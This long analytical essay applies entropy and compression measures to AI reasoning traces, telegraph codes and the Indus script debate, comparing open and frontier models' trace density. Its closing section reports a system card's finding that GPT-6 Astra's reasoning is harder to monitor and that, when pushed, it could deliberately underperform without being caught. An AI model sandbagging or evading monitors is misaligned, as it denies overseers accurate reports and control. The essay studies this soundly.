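Their measure of drift covers the trace and the answer together, so it could in theory register some changes of this kind. They consider a model that correctly answers a problem people usually get wrong, while its traces remain close to what people write. Its reasoning must then look incorrect even though its answers are correct, and they conclude that the meaning of the reasoning must have changed. Alternatively, the model may reach its answer without relying on the trace. In either case, the evidence is in the relation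 between the trace and the answer, so a cross-entropy computed only on the wording of the trace would miss it.

Shannon's measure of what the reader still doesn't know is the equivocation, the entropy that remains in the message once the receiver has the signal. In his example, a line transmits 1,000 random binary digits per second and gets one in 100 wrong. The equivocation is 81 bits per second, so only 919 bits per second get through.

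If a reader of the four-symbol text thinks it equally likely that the writer has or has not swapped C and D, the equivocation is one bit for the entire text, however long it is. That bit determines how to read a quarter of the symbols. Dividing it by the length of a long text would give a figure near zero, which would hide the problem. The same calculation for a reasoning trace would require the probability of each thing the model might have meant, which the text alone does not provide.

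### A codebook for agent failures

A writer and reader who share a codebook, a list of private terms with their definitions, can use very short messages and still understand each other. Shannon mentioned commercial telegraph codes, in which groups of four or five letters stood for common words and phrases. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses language models to write codebooks for the failures of AI agents, systems in which a model works through a task in many steps, often with tools. The software goes through records of an agent's runs and produces a list of failure types with definitions. For example, Premature_Reasoning_Truncation means that the "agent stops a multi-step chain before reaching a final answer".

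Cemri and colleagues measured how compact the codes were using 223 traces of coding agents and a list of 30 codes. Other models, acting as judges, had described the failures in free text. The unigram entropy, which depends only on how often each token occurs and not on the order, was 8.36 bits per token for the free text and 4.29 for the bare codes. Entropy of 4.29 bits is equivalent to a choice among about 20 equally common tokens, and 8.36 bits to a choice among about 330. A more cautious encoding, in which each trace has to stand on its own, came to 5.58 bits. Short samples tend to have lower measured entropy because they contain fewer different words, so the researchers also sampled the free text at the same length as the coded version. These samples had between 7.4 and 8.1 bits per token.

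These figures are for the judges' diagnoses, not the agents' own reasoning, but they show that condensed text can have lower entropy per token. Each code comes from a short list, so it is fairly easy to predict, and the detail is in the codebook, which the 4.29 figure leaves out. A reader who knows the definitions gets more meaning from each token than before the text was condensed. Someone who expected shorthand always to raise entropy would have misinterpreted the drop.

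Including the codebook changes the result. When Cemri and colleagues spread its size over all 223 traces, the coded version was about 18 times smaller under gzip. With each trace on its own, the median reduction was nine times. The codebook's size is fixed, like the constant in the invariance theorem, so its share per trace shrinks as traces are added. Unlike zlib and gzip, the codes also discard information. Each of 89% of the traces had a unique combination of codes, but nobody could reconstruct the judges' original wording from them.

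None of these numbers measures whether two readers would understand a code the same way, which Cemri and colleagues tested separately. Four language models independently labelled traces that had not been used to write the list of codes. The team accepted a list only if the models' average pairwise agreement on the broad type of failure reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Otherwise, the software merged, added or renamed codes and the models labelled again.

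The team points out that this shows the codes are used consistently but doesn't show that they are correct. To test correctness, they used 117 agent traces that four software engineers had annotated by hand. With the same models and prompts, a machine-written list produced closer agreement with the engineers than the benchmark's own hand-written categories did (0.682 against 0.516).

Readers need the right list to understand the short labels. In the list for a group of agents that solve olympiad problems, B.6 stands for a mismatch when a coordinator combines the agents' results. But in a list for a coding agent, B.6 stands for a plan that skips the verification loop. A reader with the wrong list would misunderstand every B.6, and nothing in the text would show the error.

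### Density and sharing are separate

A text can be dense or redundant whether or not the reader shares its code. The table measures density with a general compressor, so "dense" means a text contains few repeats.

| | The reader shares the code | The reader does not share the code |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | The moves of a chess game in standard notation, read by a chess player | The same moves, read by someone who has never learned the notation |
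| Redundant | A passage in Basic English, read by an English speaker | Pages of repetitive full sentences in which "verified" means "looks plausible", read by someone who takes the word literally |

The two entries in the top row are the same text, so they have the same compression ratio and the same entropy under any given model. Learning chess notation would move the second reader into the first column without any change to the text. In the bottom row, the reader who takes "verified" literally may not realise that there is anything to learn.

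## Entropy as evidence about telegraph codes and undeciphered scripts

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, telegraph companies usually charged by the word, so businesses bought printed codebooks in which one code word stood for a whole phrase. An often-quoted example is AYYLU, which meant "Not clearly coded, repeat more clearly" and let the sender pay for one word instead of six.

Without the codebook, the receiver can't recover the phrase from its five-letter code. If a codebook has 100,000 entries, picking one takes at most 16.6 bits, whether the entry is a greeting or a detailed order for cotton.

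A wrong reading can also look like a right one. In the US Supreme Court case *Primrose v. Western Union* (1894), a Philadelphia wool dealer had used a private code with his agent in Kansas. "Bay" meant "I have bought" and "quo" meant "five hundred thousand pounds", so "bay all kinds quo" replaced nine words with four. The telegraph company delivered "buy" instead of "bay", which differs by one dot in Morse code. The agent took this as an order and bought about 300,000 pounds of wool, and the dealer claimed a loss of over $20,000. A language model trained on ordinary English would probably have found the wrong telegram more predictable than the right one.

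### The Indus signs

Archaeologists who find an undeciphered inscription have the message without the codebook, and they may not know whether the signs represent a language. Musical notation, heraldry and traffic signs carry information without representing the words of any language.

The Indus civilisation flourished from about 2600 to 1900 BCE in what is now eastern Pakistan and north-western India. Its people left about 4,000 inscriptions, mostly on seals, averaging about five signs each. Scholars generally assumed that the signs were writing, but in 2004 Steve Farmer, the computational linguist Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that they were religious or political symbols.

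Rao, Yadav and colleagues, in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*, a one-page paper in *Science* in 2009, brought conditional entropy to the question. This is the average uncertainty about the next sign for someone who already knows the current one:

$$C = \sum_i P(i) \sum_j P(j \mid i) \log_2 \frac{1}{P(j \mid i)}$$

Here $P(i)$ is how common sign $i$ is, and $P(j \mid i)$ is how often sign $j$ comes next after it. If a text repeats A, B, C, D forever, each sign determines the next and the conditional entropy is 0. If the four signs are equally common and follow one another at random, the conditional entropy is 2 bits. Languages fall in between. In English, "q" nearly determines the next letter, while "t" leaves several likely choices.

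Rao and colleagues used 1,548 lines of Indus text containing 7,000 signs of 417 different kinds. They compared these with Sumerian, Old Tamil, Sanskrit, English, DNA, bacterial proteins and a program written in Fortran. They also generated two artificial controls, one in which any sign was equally likely to follow any other and one in which each sign had exactly one possible successor. The 417 signs can form 173,889 pairs, most of which never occur in a sample of 7,000 signs, so the researchers used a standard smoothing technique to estimate the probabilities of the missing pairs.

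The conditional entropy of the Indus texts was close to that of the languages. It was between the values for English words and English letters, well below those for DNA and proteins, and above that for Fortran. Single-sign entropy had not separated the groups, because the rigid control's value was in the middle of the languages' values. Rao and colleagues concluded only that their results "increase the probability that the script represents language", adding to earlier evidence of structure in the sign sequences.

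The entropy values also depended on the choice of unit. The Indus signs were closest to Old Tamil, which fits a popular theory that the Indus people spoke a related language. But Rao and colleagues had counted Tamil in syllable-like characters. Sanskrit's entropy was higher than Tamil's when they counted it the same way, and lower when they split it into consonants and vowels. They therefore did not treat the match as strong evidence about which language the signs might represent.

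### Sproat's objections

Sproat objected in *Ancient Symbols, Computational Linguistics, and the Reviewing Practices of the General Science Journals* (2010) that the two artificial controls resembled no real symbol system. In one, each sign determined the next, so the signs after the first would add no information. In the other, all signs were equally common, which is nearly as unlikely in a real system because the things that symbols represent are not equally common.

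Rao and colleagues had compared the random control to the Vinča signs of prehistoric south-eastern Europe, and the rigid control to the symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones (kudurrus). Sproat replied that the leading authority on the Vinča signs did not describe them as random in general. On the kudurrus, some symbols occur twice in the same text with a different symbol after each, which a rigid order would not allow.

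Sproat also showed that meaningless text could produce the same result. He generated random text from 400 signs, a few very common and most rare, drawing each sign without regard to the one before. Its conditional entropy closely matched that of the Indus data. Rao and colleagues had plotted entropy for the 20 most common signs, then the 40 most common, and so on. The curve for Sproat's text climbs and then levels off below the maximum, much as it does for a language, because the common signs add a lot of uncertainty and the rare ones add little.

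Rob Lee, Philip Jonathan and Pauline Ziman made a similar claim about Scotland, using more elaborate entropy measures to argue that the carved symbols of the Picts, an Iron Age people, were writing. Their method had the same problem, as Sproat found when he applied it to 545 kudurru symbols and it classified them as a script with signs for words. It also classified 75 sequences of dice throws as a script with signs for syllables.

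In *A Response to Richard Sproat on Random Systems, Writing, and Entropy*, Lee, Jonathan and Ziman proposed shuffling the symbols of a text many times and checking whether the original had a lower conditional entropy than every shuffled version. This was true of the Pictish symbols and 80% of the known scripts, but not of randomly generated sets. They accepted the result for the kudurrus because they defined writing broadly, as conventional marks that communicate information. Sproat thought this definition made the claim trivial, since mathematical equations would then be writing too and nobody had doubted that the Pictish symbols meant something.

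The shuffling test does detect the dice, but it shows only that the order of the symbols matters. A non-linguistic system with a customary order would also pass.

### Evidence and the tiger's stripes

Rao, Yadav and colleagues (2010), in *Entropy, the Indus Script, and Language*, said that Sproat had attacked a claim they never made. They did not think language-like entropy proved the signs were writing, and they held that nobody could prove either view without a decipherment. They treated entropy as one piece of evidence among several, and compared it to seeing stripes in a dim jungle, which makes a tiger more likely even though the animal could be a zebra.

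They also answered the random-text example. When each sign is independent of the last, knowing the last sign does not help predict the next, so conditional entropy equals the entropy of single signs. Their 2009 supplement reports that the preceding sign did help in the Indus texts, using perplexity, the number of equally likely choices that would be just as uncertain. Perplexity fell from about 69 when their model ignored the preceding sign to about 27 when the model used it, a drop in entropy of about 1.4 bits. Longer contexts lowered perplexity only slightly more, to about 25.

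Rao and colleagues extended the analysis to block entropy, the entropy of whole sequences of up to six signs. The Indus texts again fell among the languages. DNA, proteins and a Beethoven sonata had higher block entropy, and Fortran had lower. They also listed other script-like features. The signs run in lines, usually from right to left, and appear on many kinds of object. Four inscriptions found abroad use familiar signs in unusual orders, perhaps because they record a different language.

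The argument from stripes depends on how many other animals have them. In odds form, for a feature $F$ and the hypotheses "language" ($L$) and "not language" ($N$):

$$\frac{P(L \mid F)}{P(N \mid F)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(F \mid L)}{P(F \mid N)}$$

Suppose that 90% of writing systems and 10% of other symbol systems have entropies in the range of the Indus texts. Someone who starts at even odds should then move to a 90% probability of language. But if 80% of the other systems fall in the range as well, the probability rises only to 53%. (These percentages are invented.)

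Sproat made essentially this point in *Reply to Rao et al. and Lee et al.* He argued that Rao and colleagues had tested too few human-made symbol systems to estimate the second percentage, and he questioned whether DNA and proteins were relevant at all. He added that they had never defined the linguistic range statistically and that Fortran lay only a little below it. He also listed the script-like features of the kudurru symbols, which nobody thinks are writing: they often stand in lines, the symbols of more important gods tend to come first, and some symbols join together.

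### The wider comparison

In *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (2014), Sproat supplied much of the missing data. He compiled seven non-linguistic collections: kudurru, Vinča and Pictish symbols, totem poles, the painted stars on Pennsylvania German barns, sequences of weather-forecast icons, and Asian emoticons. He compared them with 14 samples of writing, including Korean coded in two ways, and tested a subset of the Indus texts separately.

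Conditional entropy did not separate the two groups. The kudurru symbols, which Rao and colleagues had expected to be near the rigid extreme, had the highest value, and Chinese had the lowest. The Indus texts were in the middle, among both kinds of system. Small samples tend to give higher estimates, and the kudurru collection has only 939 symbols, but when Sproat cut an Arabic collection to 100 lines, the effect was too small to explain the whole result. He could not reproduce the 2009 calculation exactly because the paper left out some details of the smoothing.

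He estimated block entropy with Rao's method, and the groups overlapped again. The difference between them was not statistically significant for conditional entropy (p = 0.54) or for blocks of any length from one to six (p ≥ 0.30). With only 21 collections, the test could have missed a modest difference, but a difference that small would make entropy weak evidence about any one script.

A measure of repetition did better. Sproat counted the symbols that had appeared earlier in the same text and calculated what share of them came directly after an earlier copy. In A A B A C D B, three symbols are repeats (two As and a B), and only one directly follows an earlier copy, so the rate is 0.33.

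| Collection | Kind | Adjacent-repeat rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barn stars | Not language | 0.86 |
| Sumerian | Language | 0.67 |
| Totem poles | Not language | 0.63 |
| Indus seals | Disputed | 0.58 |
| Pictish symbols | Disputed | 0.26 |
| Kudurru symbols | Not language | 0.099 |
| Chinese | Language | 0.048 |
| English letters | Language | 0.035 |

With a cut-off at 0.10, the measure clearly misclassified only Sumerian and the kudurrus. Sproat then trained 100 simple classifiers on different selections of the collections, using the repetition rate and the entropy measures. On average, they were right about 80% of the time on systems not used in their training, compared with 66% for always answering "language". Of the 100, 98 classified the Indus signs as non-linguistic, and 84 of them used only the repetition rate.

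Sproat himself pointed out that text length seriously complicates the comparison. A short text has less room for repeats, and any repeat is more likely to be adjacent. His non-linguistic texts were shorter on average, and the Indus texts are very short. When he recalculated the repetition rate on texts trimmed to six symbols, 85 classifiers still labeled the Indus signs non-linguistic, but they averaged only 63% accuracy, slightly below the score for always answering "language". He argued that length is itself relevant, because a script in use for 700 years should have produced some long texts. Supporters of the writing theory suggest that longer texts existed on materials that have since decayed. Sproat finds this doubtful because archaeologists have found no pens, styluses or ink pots.

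In *On statistical measures and ancient writing systems*, Rao, Lee and colleagues (2015) replied that Sproat had misunderstood their approach and described their methods inaccurately. The exchange did not settle whether the signs are writing.

### What carries over to reasoning traces

Both sides accept that the Indus signs have structure. The statistics are evidence against both a random order of equally likely signs and a rigid sequence, but the structure could come from a language or some other convention. The entropy measurements did not show what any inscription meant.

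Whether a sequence looks random depends on the unit chosen as the symbol. DNA had nearly the maximum entropy when Rao and colleagues treated its four bases as the symbols. Sproat objected that the information is in sequences thousands of bases long, and that a system can look random base by base and still be highly structured. Someone who finds high entropy among the characters or tokens of a reasoning trace could likewise wrongly conclude that it is random, because the structure may be at the level of whole steps.

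Researchers studying reasoning traces can collect enough text to avoid the sampling problems of the Indus studies, and they know that the model learned from human language. The main uncertainty is whether particular words still have their usual meanings, which is closer to the case of "bay" and "buy" than to that of the Indus seals.

Researchers can also experiment on the model that wrote a trace, which they cannot do with the scribes who wrote the Indus script. They can change the trace and let the model continue from it, as in Jose's experiment with illegible passages. For example, they could replace "watchers" with "graders" throughout an o3 trace and see whether the model's later steps change. If the steps stay the same across many traces, the model is probably treating the words as equivalent or ignoring both. Deleting the word would help to distinguish these possibilities, and neither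 experiment needs an entropy calculation.

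## Compression ratios measured on model reasoning

Two studies from 2026 used zlib to compare the compression ratios of reasoning text from different models. Kaiser and colleagues tested twelve open models from 2025, some of which repeated themselves heavily. Luo and colleagues tested four closed frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, whose text was short and hard to compress. Both sets of results are easy to misread without knowing how zlib calculates the ratio.

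### How zlib shrinks a text

zlib treats a text as a string of bytes and works through it from beginning to end. At each position it searches the previous 32,768 bytes (32 KB) for an earlier copy of what comes next. If it finds a match of at least three bytes, it can replace the new copy with a back-reference, which is a pair of numbers giving how far back to go and how many bytes to copy. If it finds no useful match, it keeps the byte as it is.

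A trace from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, one of the models that Kaiser and colleagues tested, shows this. While checking whether a long list of rules had changed a character's clothing, the model wrote "rule 17 didn't, rule 18 didn't" and so on, from rule 11 to rule 56. Each item takes 16 characters and usually differs from the previous one in a single digit, so for most items zlib stores the new digit and a back-reference that means "go back 16 bytes and copy 15".

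zlib then shortens what is left by giving frequent symbols short codes and rare symbols long ones. This is Huffman coding, and Shannon's code for the four-symbol text (0, 10, 110 and 111) is an example of it. The symbols here are the leftover bytes and the numbers in the back-references. In a long text, zlib usually builds a new set of codes for each block and stores a description of the codes alongside the data. For a short text it can use a built-in set instead. With the built-in codes, the back-reference in the rule list costs 15 bits and the digit costs 8, so an item that took 128 bits now takes 23. The list shrinks to about a fifth of its original size, or less if zlib builds its own codes.

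Zlib searches for repeats only within the previous 32 KB of text, which holds about 8,000 tokens of English at an average of roughly four characters per token. Some models in these studies write 15,000 tokens or more per problem. If a model repeats an argument word for word 40,000 characters later, zlib finds no earlier copy within that window and stores the argument again as new text, so the compression ratio misses repetition over long distances.

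### What distorts the ratio

Compression ratios depend on text length. At the start of a text, zlib has nothing to refer back to, and every compressed file has a few bytes of fixed overhead. The 27-character shorthand "48 apples, 6 boxes: 8 each." grows to 35 bytes, a ratio of 1.30. As a text gets longer, the overhead matters less and more phrases have an earlier copy, so the ratio falls even if the style stays the same.

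The approximate values below come from arithmetic and from how zlib usually behaves on English.

| Text | Approximate zlib ratio |
|---|---|
| One phrase repeated for 100,000 characters | below 0.01 |
| The list of rules 11 to 56 | 0.2 or lower |
| 100,000 characters of English prose | 0.35 to 0.4 |
| A long string of random digits | 0.42 to 0.5 |
| 1,000 characters of English prose | 0.5 to 0.6 |
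| A long string of random letters and spaces | 0.6 |
| The 27-character shorthand | 1.3 |

A paragraph or two of plain English can have a higher compression ratio than a book-length string of random digits, so a ratio is almost impossible to interpret without the length of the text.

**Digits and equations.** A random digit carries 3.32 bits but takes up 8 bits in the file, so the best possible ratio for random digits is 0.415. A trace full of unrelated numbers will therefore look denser than prose, however wordy the explanation around the numbers is. zlib also knows no arithmetic. After "101 × 4161 =" only one result is correct, but zlib stores 420261 as if any six digits could have followed. (A language model's own predictions can register that the digits were expected.)

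Equations can also lower the ratio. A model that works through algebra line by line copies most of each line into the next, and zlib stores the copies in few bytes. Skipping the intermediate lines removes these copies and raises the ratio.

A trace's compression ratio depends partly on the script it is written in. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for an unaccented English letter, two for a Greek letter and three for most Chinese characters. Suppose a text uses 4,096 Chinese characters equally often and in random order. Each character carries 12 bits of information but takes up 24 bits in UTF-8, so compression can at best halve the file, for a ratio of 0.5. In an encoding with two bytes per character, the best ratio for the same text would be 0.75, because the original file is smaller. A trace that switches between English and Chinese, or replaces "sqrt" with the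 symbol √, can therefore change its ratio for reasons that have nothing to do with repetition.

**Bytes or tokens.** Compression ratios usually count bytes, but developers usually pay for tokens, and information per byte can rise while information per token falls. In the earlier invented example, the ordinary trace had a ratio of 0.35, or 2.8 bits per character. Leaving out the easy steps raised the ratio to 0.41, or 3.3 bits per character. Suppose the ordinary trace averages four characters per token and the shortened trace averages three, because the tokenizer splits unusual abbreviations into small pieces. Information per token then falls from 11.2 bits to 9.9 bits.

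Compressing the token numbers directly causes a different problem. If a program stores each number in four bytes and the vocabulary has fewer than 65,536 entries, two of those bytes are always zero. For random tokens from a vocabulary of nearly that size, zlib then gives a ratio of about 0.6, even though the sequence has no pattern.

A fair comparison therefore uses the same problems, script, unit, compressor settings and text length. Length is the hardest to match. Cutting every trace to its first 2,000 characters would compare different stages of reasoning, because Luo and colleagues found that models mostly restate the problem near the beginning and check their work towards the end. The opening of a long trace would mostly restate the problem, while a trace only 2,000 characters long would contain a whole solution. A better method is to join several complete traces from each model, on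 the same problems, until the combined texts reach the same length.

### Twelve open models on a clothing puzzle

The 142,800 traces that Kaiser and colleagues measured came from models attempting CogniLoad, a set of puzzles the researchers had built. Each puzzle describes several people, lists between 20 and 250 statements (for example, everyone in a red hat puts on green socks), and asks for one fact about one person after the last statement. Ten of the models attempted about 14,000 puzzles each, and the two that the researchers reached through an online service attempted about 1,400 each.

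The compression ratio of a trace, capped at 1 as before, is $\sigma = \min(1, |\text{zlib}(\text{trace})| / |\text{trace}|)$, where the vertical bars mean size in bytes. The researchers' headline figure for a model, which they call trace-quality density, weights each trace by its number of tokens $T$:

$$q = \frac{\mathbb{E}[T\sigma]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all puzzles. The density ranged from 0.052 to 0.255. The table below shows seven of the twelve models and includes the ordinary average of $\sigma$.

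| Model | Density $q$ | Average ratio | Correct answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.052 | 0.175 | 19% | 14,690 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.108 | 0.199 | 26% | 6,858 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.149 | 0.157 | 46% | 15,046 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 68% | 9,476 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 0.214 | 0.221 | 35% | 11,060 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.231 | 0.237 | 26% | 8,005 |
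| GLM-4.5-air | 0.255 | 0.279 | 59% | 9,935 |

The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model, has the lowest density, which is a weighted average. By the ordinary average, Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the most repetitive. The two averages differ because long traces dominate the weighted one. If a model writes one trace of 2,000 tokens with a ratio of 0.30 and another of 30,000 tokens with a ratio of 0.03, the ordinary average is 0.165, but the weighted average is (600 + 900) / 32,000, or 0.047. The small DeepSeek model has nearly this pattern, which suggests that most of its traces were moderately repetitive and a minority were very long and almost entirely loops.

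The weighted figure is lower than the ordinary average for all twelve models, so longer traces compressed better. Part of this is the length effect, which would occur without any change in style. That effect is unlikely to explain a threefold gap like the small DeepSeek model's, and the excerpt that Kaiser and colleagues print from that model also shows repetition. It begins in ordinary sentences, starts to quote one of the puzzle's statements, and then drifts into a run of clauses about hats, socks and gloves that the statement probably never contained, including "wearing a green hat and wearing a green hat".

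Density did not track accuracy. The most accurate of the twelve models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, had a density in the middle of the range. Phi-4-mini-reasoning had one of the highest densities and answered about a quarter of the puzzles correctly.

EXAONE-Deep-32B shows why the compression ratio needs to be read together with length. Its density was moderate, but it wrote a lot of text for the work each puzzle required. The researchers counted the conditions and changes that a perfect solver would have to process if it followed only the person in question. For each of these, EXAONE-Deep-32B wrote 15.35 tokens of "signal" (tokens multiplied by the compression ratio), while a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 4.03. In the printed excerpt, EXAONE repeatedly returns to the list, quotes another statement and dismisses it. Each quotation is new text to the compressor, so the trace looks fairly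 dense even though most of it contributes nothing to the answer.

zlib has no access to the puzzle itself, so the first time a model quotes a statement, the quotation counts as new. This is probably a large effect on CogniLoad. Kaiser and colleagues examined the 7,568 traces that ran into the length limit there and measured two things in the final stretch of each: how many four-word or four-token sequences were repeats, and how much of the text overlapped with the prompt. On average, the repeated share was 0.50 and the overlap with the prompt was 0.78. For grade-school arithmetic problems the figures were 0.07 and 0.18, so runaway traces do not always take the form of loops. zlib has an option to load a text into its window before it starts, and loading the puzzle would make quotations as cheap to store as any other repeat.

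The ranking of models by density did not carry over to other tasks either. The researchers recomputed it for ten of the models on arithmetic word problems, logical proofs and grid puzzles. The rank correlations with the CogniLoad ranking were −0.15, 0.20 and 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With only ten models, none of these is reliably different from zero. The ranking by efficiency, measured as correct answers per 1,000 tokens, carried over much better to arithmetic and proofs (0.81 and 0.69). Density therefore seems to depend heavily on the interaction between a model and a task, and a single density figure for a model is of little use.

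Kaiser and colleagues call their compression figures "surface diagnostics" and warn that the figures do not show whether a step is valid or relevant. How dense or repetitive a trace is does not determine whether its reasoning is correct or useful.

### Repetition at matched lengths

In *Reasoning Path Compression*, Song, Jo and colleagues (2025) made an earlier comparison on two small models, controlling for length and using entropy instead of a compressor. They counted every 3-gram (a run of three neighbouring units of text) and applied Shannon's entropy formula to each distinct 3-gram's share of the total. A text that keeps repeating the same phrases has a few common 3-grams and a low 3-gram entropy.

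The researchers compared two 8-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and LongWriter-8B, a model tuned for long documents, responded to prompts that call for very long answers. At every length from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the reasoning model had lower 3-gram entropy.

The length matching matters because 3-gram entropy has a ceiling that rises with length. If every 3-gram in a text is different, the entropy is the logarithm of their number, which is about 10 bits for 1,024 tokens and 13 bits for 8,192. Longer texts tend to have higher 3-gram entropy and lower compression ratios, so without matching, a longer text can look denser by entropy and more repetitive by compression ratio.

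3-gram entropy also reacts less strongly to copying. Suppose a text of 8,192 tokens is a 4,096-token passage written twice. Nearly every 3-gram occurs twice, which lowers the entropy from 13 bits to 12. The compression ratio would fall by almost half, because zlib can store the second copy as back-references if the first is still in its window.

The comparison is weak because the two models did different tasks. Mathematical text reuses variable names and stock phrases whether or not a reasoning model wrote it, while variety is valued in long-form writing. Song and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that reasoning repeats itself. They may well be right, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of mathematics.

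The rest of their work gives some indirect support. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has written and uses them to write the next one. Song and colleagues periodically deleted the stored results that received the least attention from the model's recent tokens, until only a quarter remained. The accuracy of QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, on the same competition fell only from 79.5% to 78.3%. The model evidently didn't need direct access to most of what it had written, although a deleted token may already have influenced later ones.

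### GPT-6 Astra and three other frontier models

The findings of repetition come from models released in 2025. In September 2026, Luo and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Neither company publishes its models' full reasoning, so the researchers elicited reasoning text from the models. They caution that this text may differ from the native reasoning.

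They used 80 competition mathematics problems, 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very difficult academic questions) and 100 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench. On all three, Astra's output was the shortest and its reasoning text had the highest compression ratio. The paper plots the ratios and does not list them, so the ranking is all that can be reported with confidence. The lengths are available:

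| Model | Mathematics | Humanity's Last Exam | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,752 | 652 | 939 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,925 | 2,214 | 2,665 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16,283 | 3,627 | 12,696 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27,851 | 10,705 | 26,416 |

The figures are average output tokens, including the final answer. Astra was accurate despite its short output, with the best scores of the four on mathematics (93.8%) and Humanity's Last Exam (32%), and on programming it was one point behind Sol, at 89%. The providers also report how many tokens each model uses for hidden reasoning. The four models rank in the same order by those counts on all three sets of problems, so Astra's brevity is not simply a result of how the researchers obtained the text.

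The ranking by compression ratio is harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues ran zlib at its most thorough setting on each trace and averaged the ratios without matching the traces for length. On the programming problems, Sonnet's output was 28 times as long as Astra's. This difference in length would give Astra a higher ratio even if both texts were written in the same style. The models also ran at different settings, which the researchers found affect how much a model writes. The ratios alone therefore can't show that Astra's style is denser.

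#### What the dense text looks like

The best evidence that Astra writes differently is a set of matched excerpts in which the models do the same piece of work. In one problem, they have to subtract two equations, $a^2+ab+b^2=3(a+b)$ and $a^2+ac+c^2=3(a+c)$, and find the value of $a+b+c$. Astra writes:

> Subtract first two gives (b-c)(a+b+c-3)=0 so sum3.

Astra's version is 50 characters. Sol's is about 100 because it writes out the result of the subtraction and then factors it. Opus's is about 175, and three of its lines end with the same expression, 3(b-c). zlib would store the second and third copies in fewer bytes than the first. Leaving out steps raises the ratio because it removes such copies, and Astra's version has none.

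Astra also omits the condition that $b$ and $c$ are different, which Sol and Opus both include. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so $a+b+c=3$ follows only under that condition. A reader who remembers the problem can supply the condition, but a reader checking the proof from the trace alone can't tell whether Astra accounted for it.

The other excerpts are similar. To check a long division, Astra states the result and adds "yes", while Sol and Opus multiply the result back out. To count the outer electrons in a molecule with 12 carbon, 18 hydrogen and 6 oxygen atoms, Astra writes 48+18+36=102. Sol and Opus first state that each carbon atom contributes 4, each hydrogen 1 and each oxygen 6. Anyone who has studied chemistry can fill in those numbers.

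The longest example is a murder-mystery puzzle in which the solver has to work out which guest was in which room during each of four hours. Sol goes through the clues in order and argues with itself about what each one means. Astra labels the hours a, b, c and d and soon writes:

> Scarlett and Green exclusive room b c, Scarlett ballroom d.

With the puzzle at hand, one can work out that Scarlett and Green were alone together in the same room for the second and third hours and that Scarlett was in the ballroom for the fourth. Luo and colleagues note that Astra leaves out articles, auxiliary verbs and punctuation. But the words keep their usual meanings, and the model introduces its own abbreviation for the hours. These excerpts are terse, whereas "marinade" and "Ear illusions" in GPT-5's traces appear to be idiosyncratic. (Weaker models nevertheless had trouble using some of Astra's text.)

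#### Fewer steps or shorter ones

Luo and colleagues examined whether Astra writes shorter steps or fewer of them. They split the traces into sentence-like units and had a language model label each one by its function, such as planning, calculating or checking. All four models had a broadly similar mix of functions. For most functions, Astra's units had about as many characters as Sol's and Opus's, but the total amount of text differed greatly. The researchers concluded that Astra's traces are short mainly because it writes down fewer intermediate steps.

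This conclusion fits poorly with their description of Astra's style as telegraphic, perhaps partly because of how they split the text. A new unit started after a blank line, or after a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or semicolon followed by a space. If Astra omits punctuation, several clipped steps can end up in one unit, which would make its steps look longer than they are. The subtraction example is consistent with this, since Astra does in one unit what Sol does in three. Both explanations are probably partly true.

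They also reconstructed the path of each solution to the mathematics problems as a tree. A language model outlined the steps in a trace and then matched each passage to the steps it addressed. The tree gained a new branch whenever the trace returned to an earlier step. A tree's width is the largest number of passages at any one step, its depth is the furthest step the trace reached, and its size is the total number of passages. The table gives the medians.

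| Model | Width | Depth | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 11 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 12 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.5 | 13 | 136 |

The typical solutions were about equally deep, but Astra rarely went back to try something again. A model that returns to an earlier step tends to copy out the same expressions, and zlib stores those copies in few bytes, which lowers the compression ratio. Part of Astra's high ratio therefore likely comes from going back less often, which, if anything, makes a trace easier to follow.

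Tree depth is hard to compare between models because the outline is specific to each trace, so step 8 in one tree may correspond to step 5 in another. Using averages instead of medians also changes the result, making Astra's trees the deepest, at 14.9 steps against 11.2 to 12.4 for the others. Branching explains only some of the difference in length. On average, Sonnet's trees had about four times as many passages as Astra's, but its output was 16 times as long.

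#### What OpenAI says about Astra's reasoning

OpenAI, which has access to the hidden reasoning, describes the same trend. In a safety report that Luo and colleagues quote, it says that Astra has a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning". A model that no longer needs to write out a multiplication will produce shorter text without hiding anything, but a lower propensity to write out reasoning could also affect steps that a monitor would want to see.

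OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. It states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information, and that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitor, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

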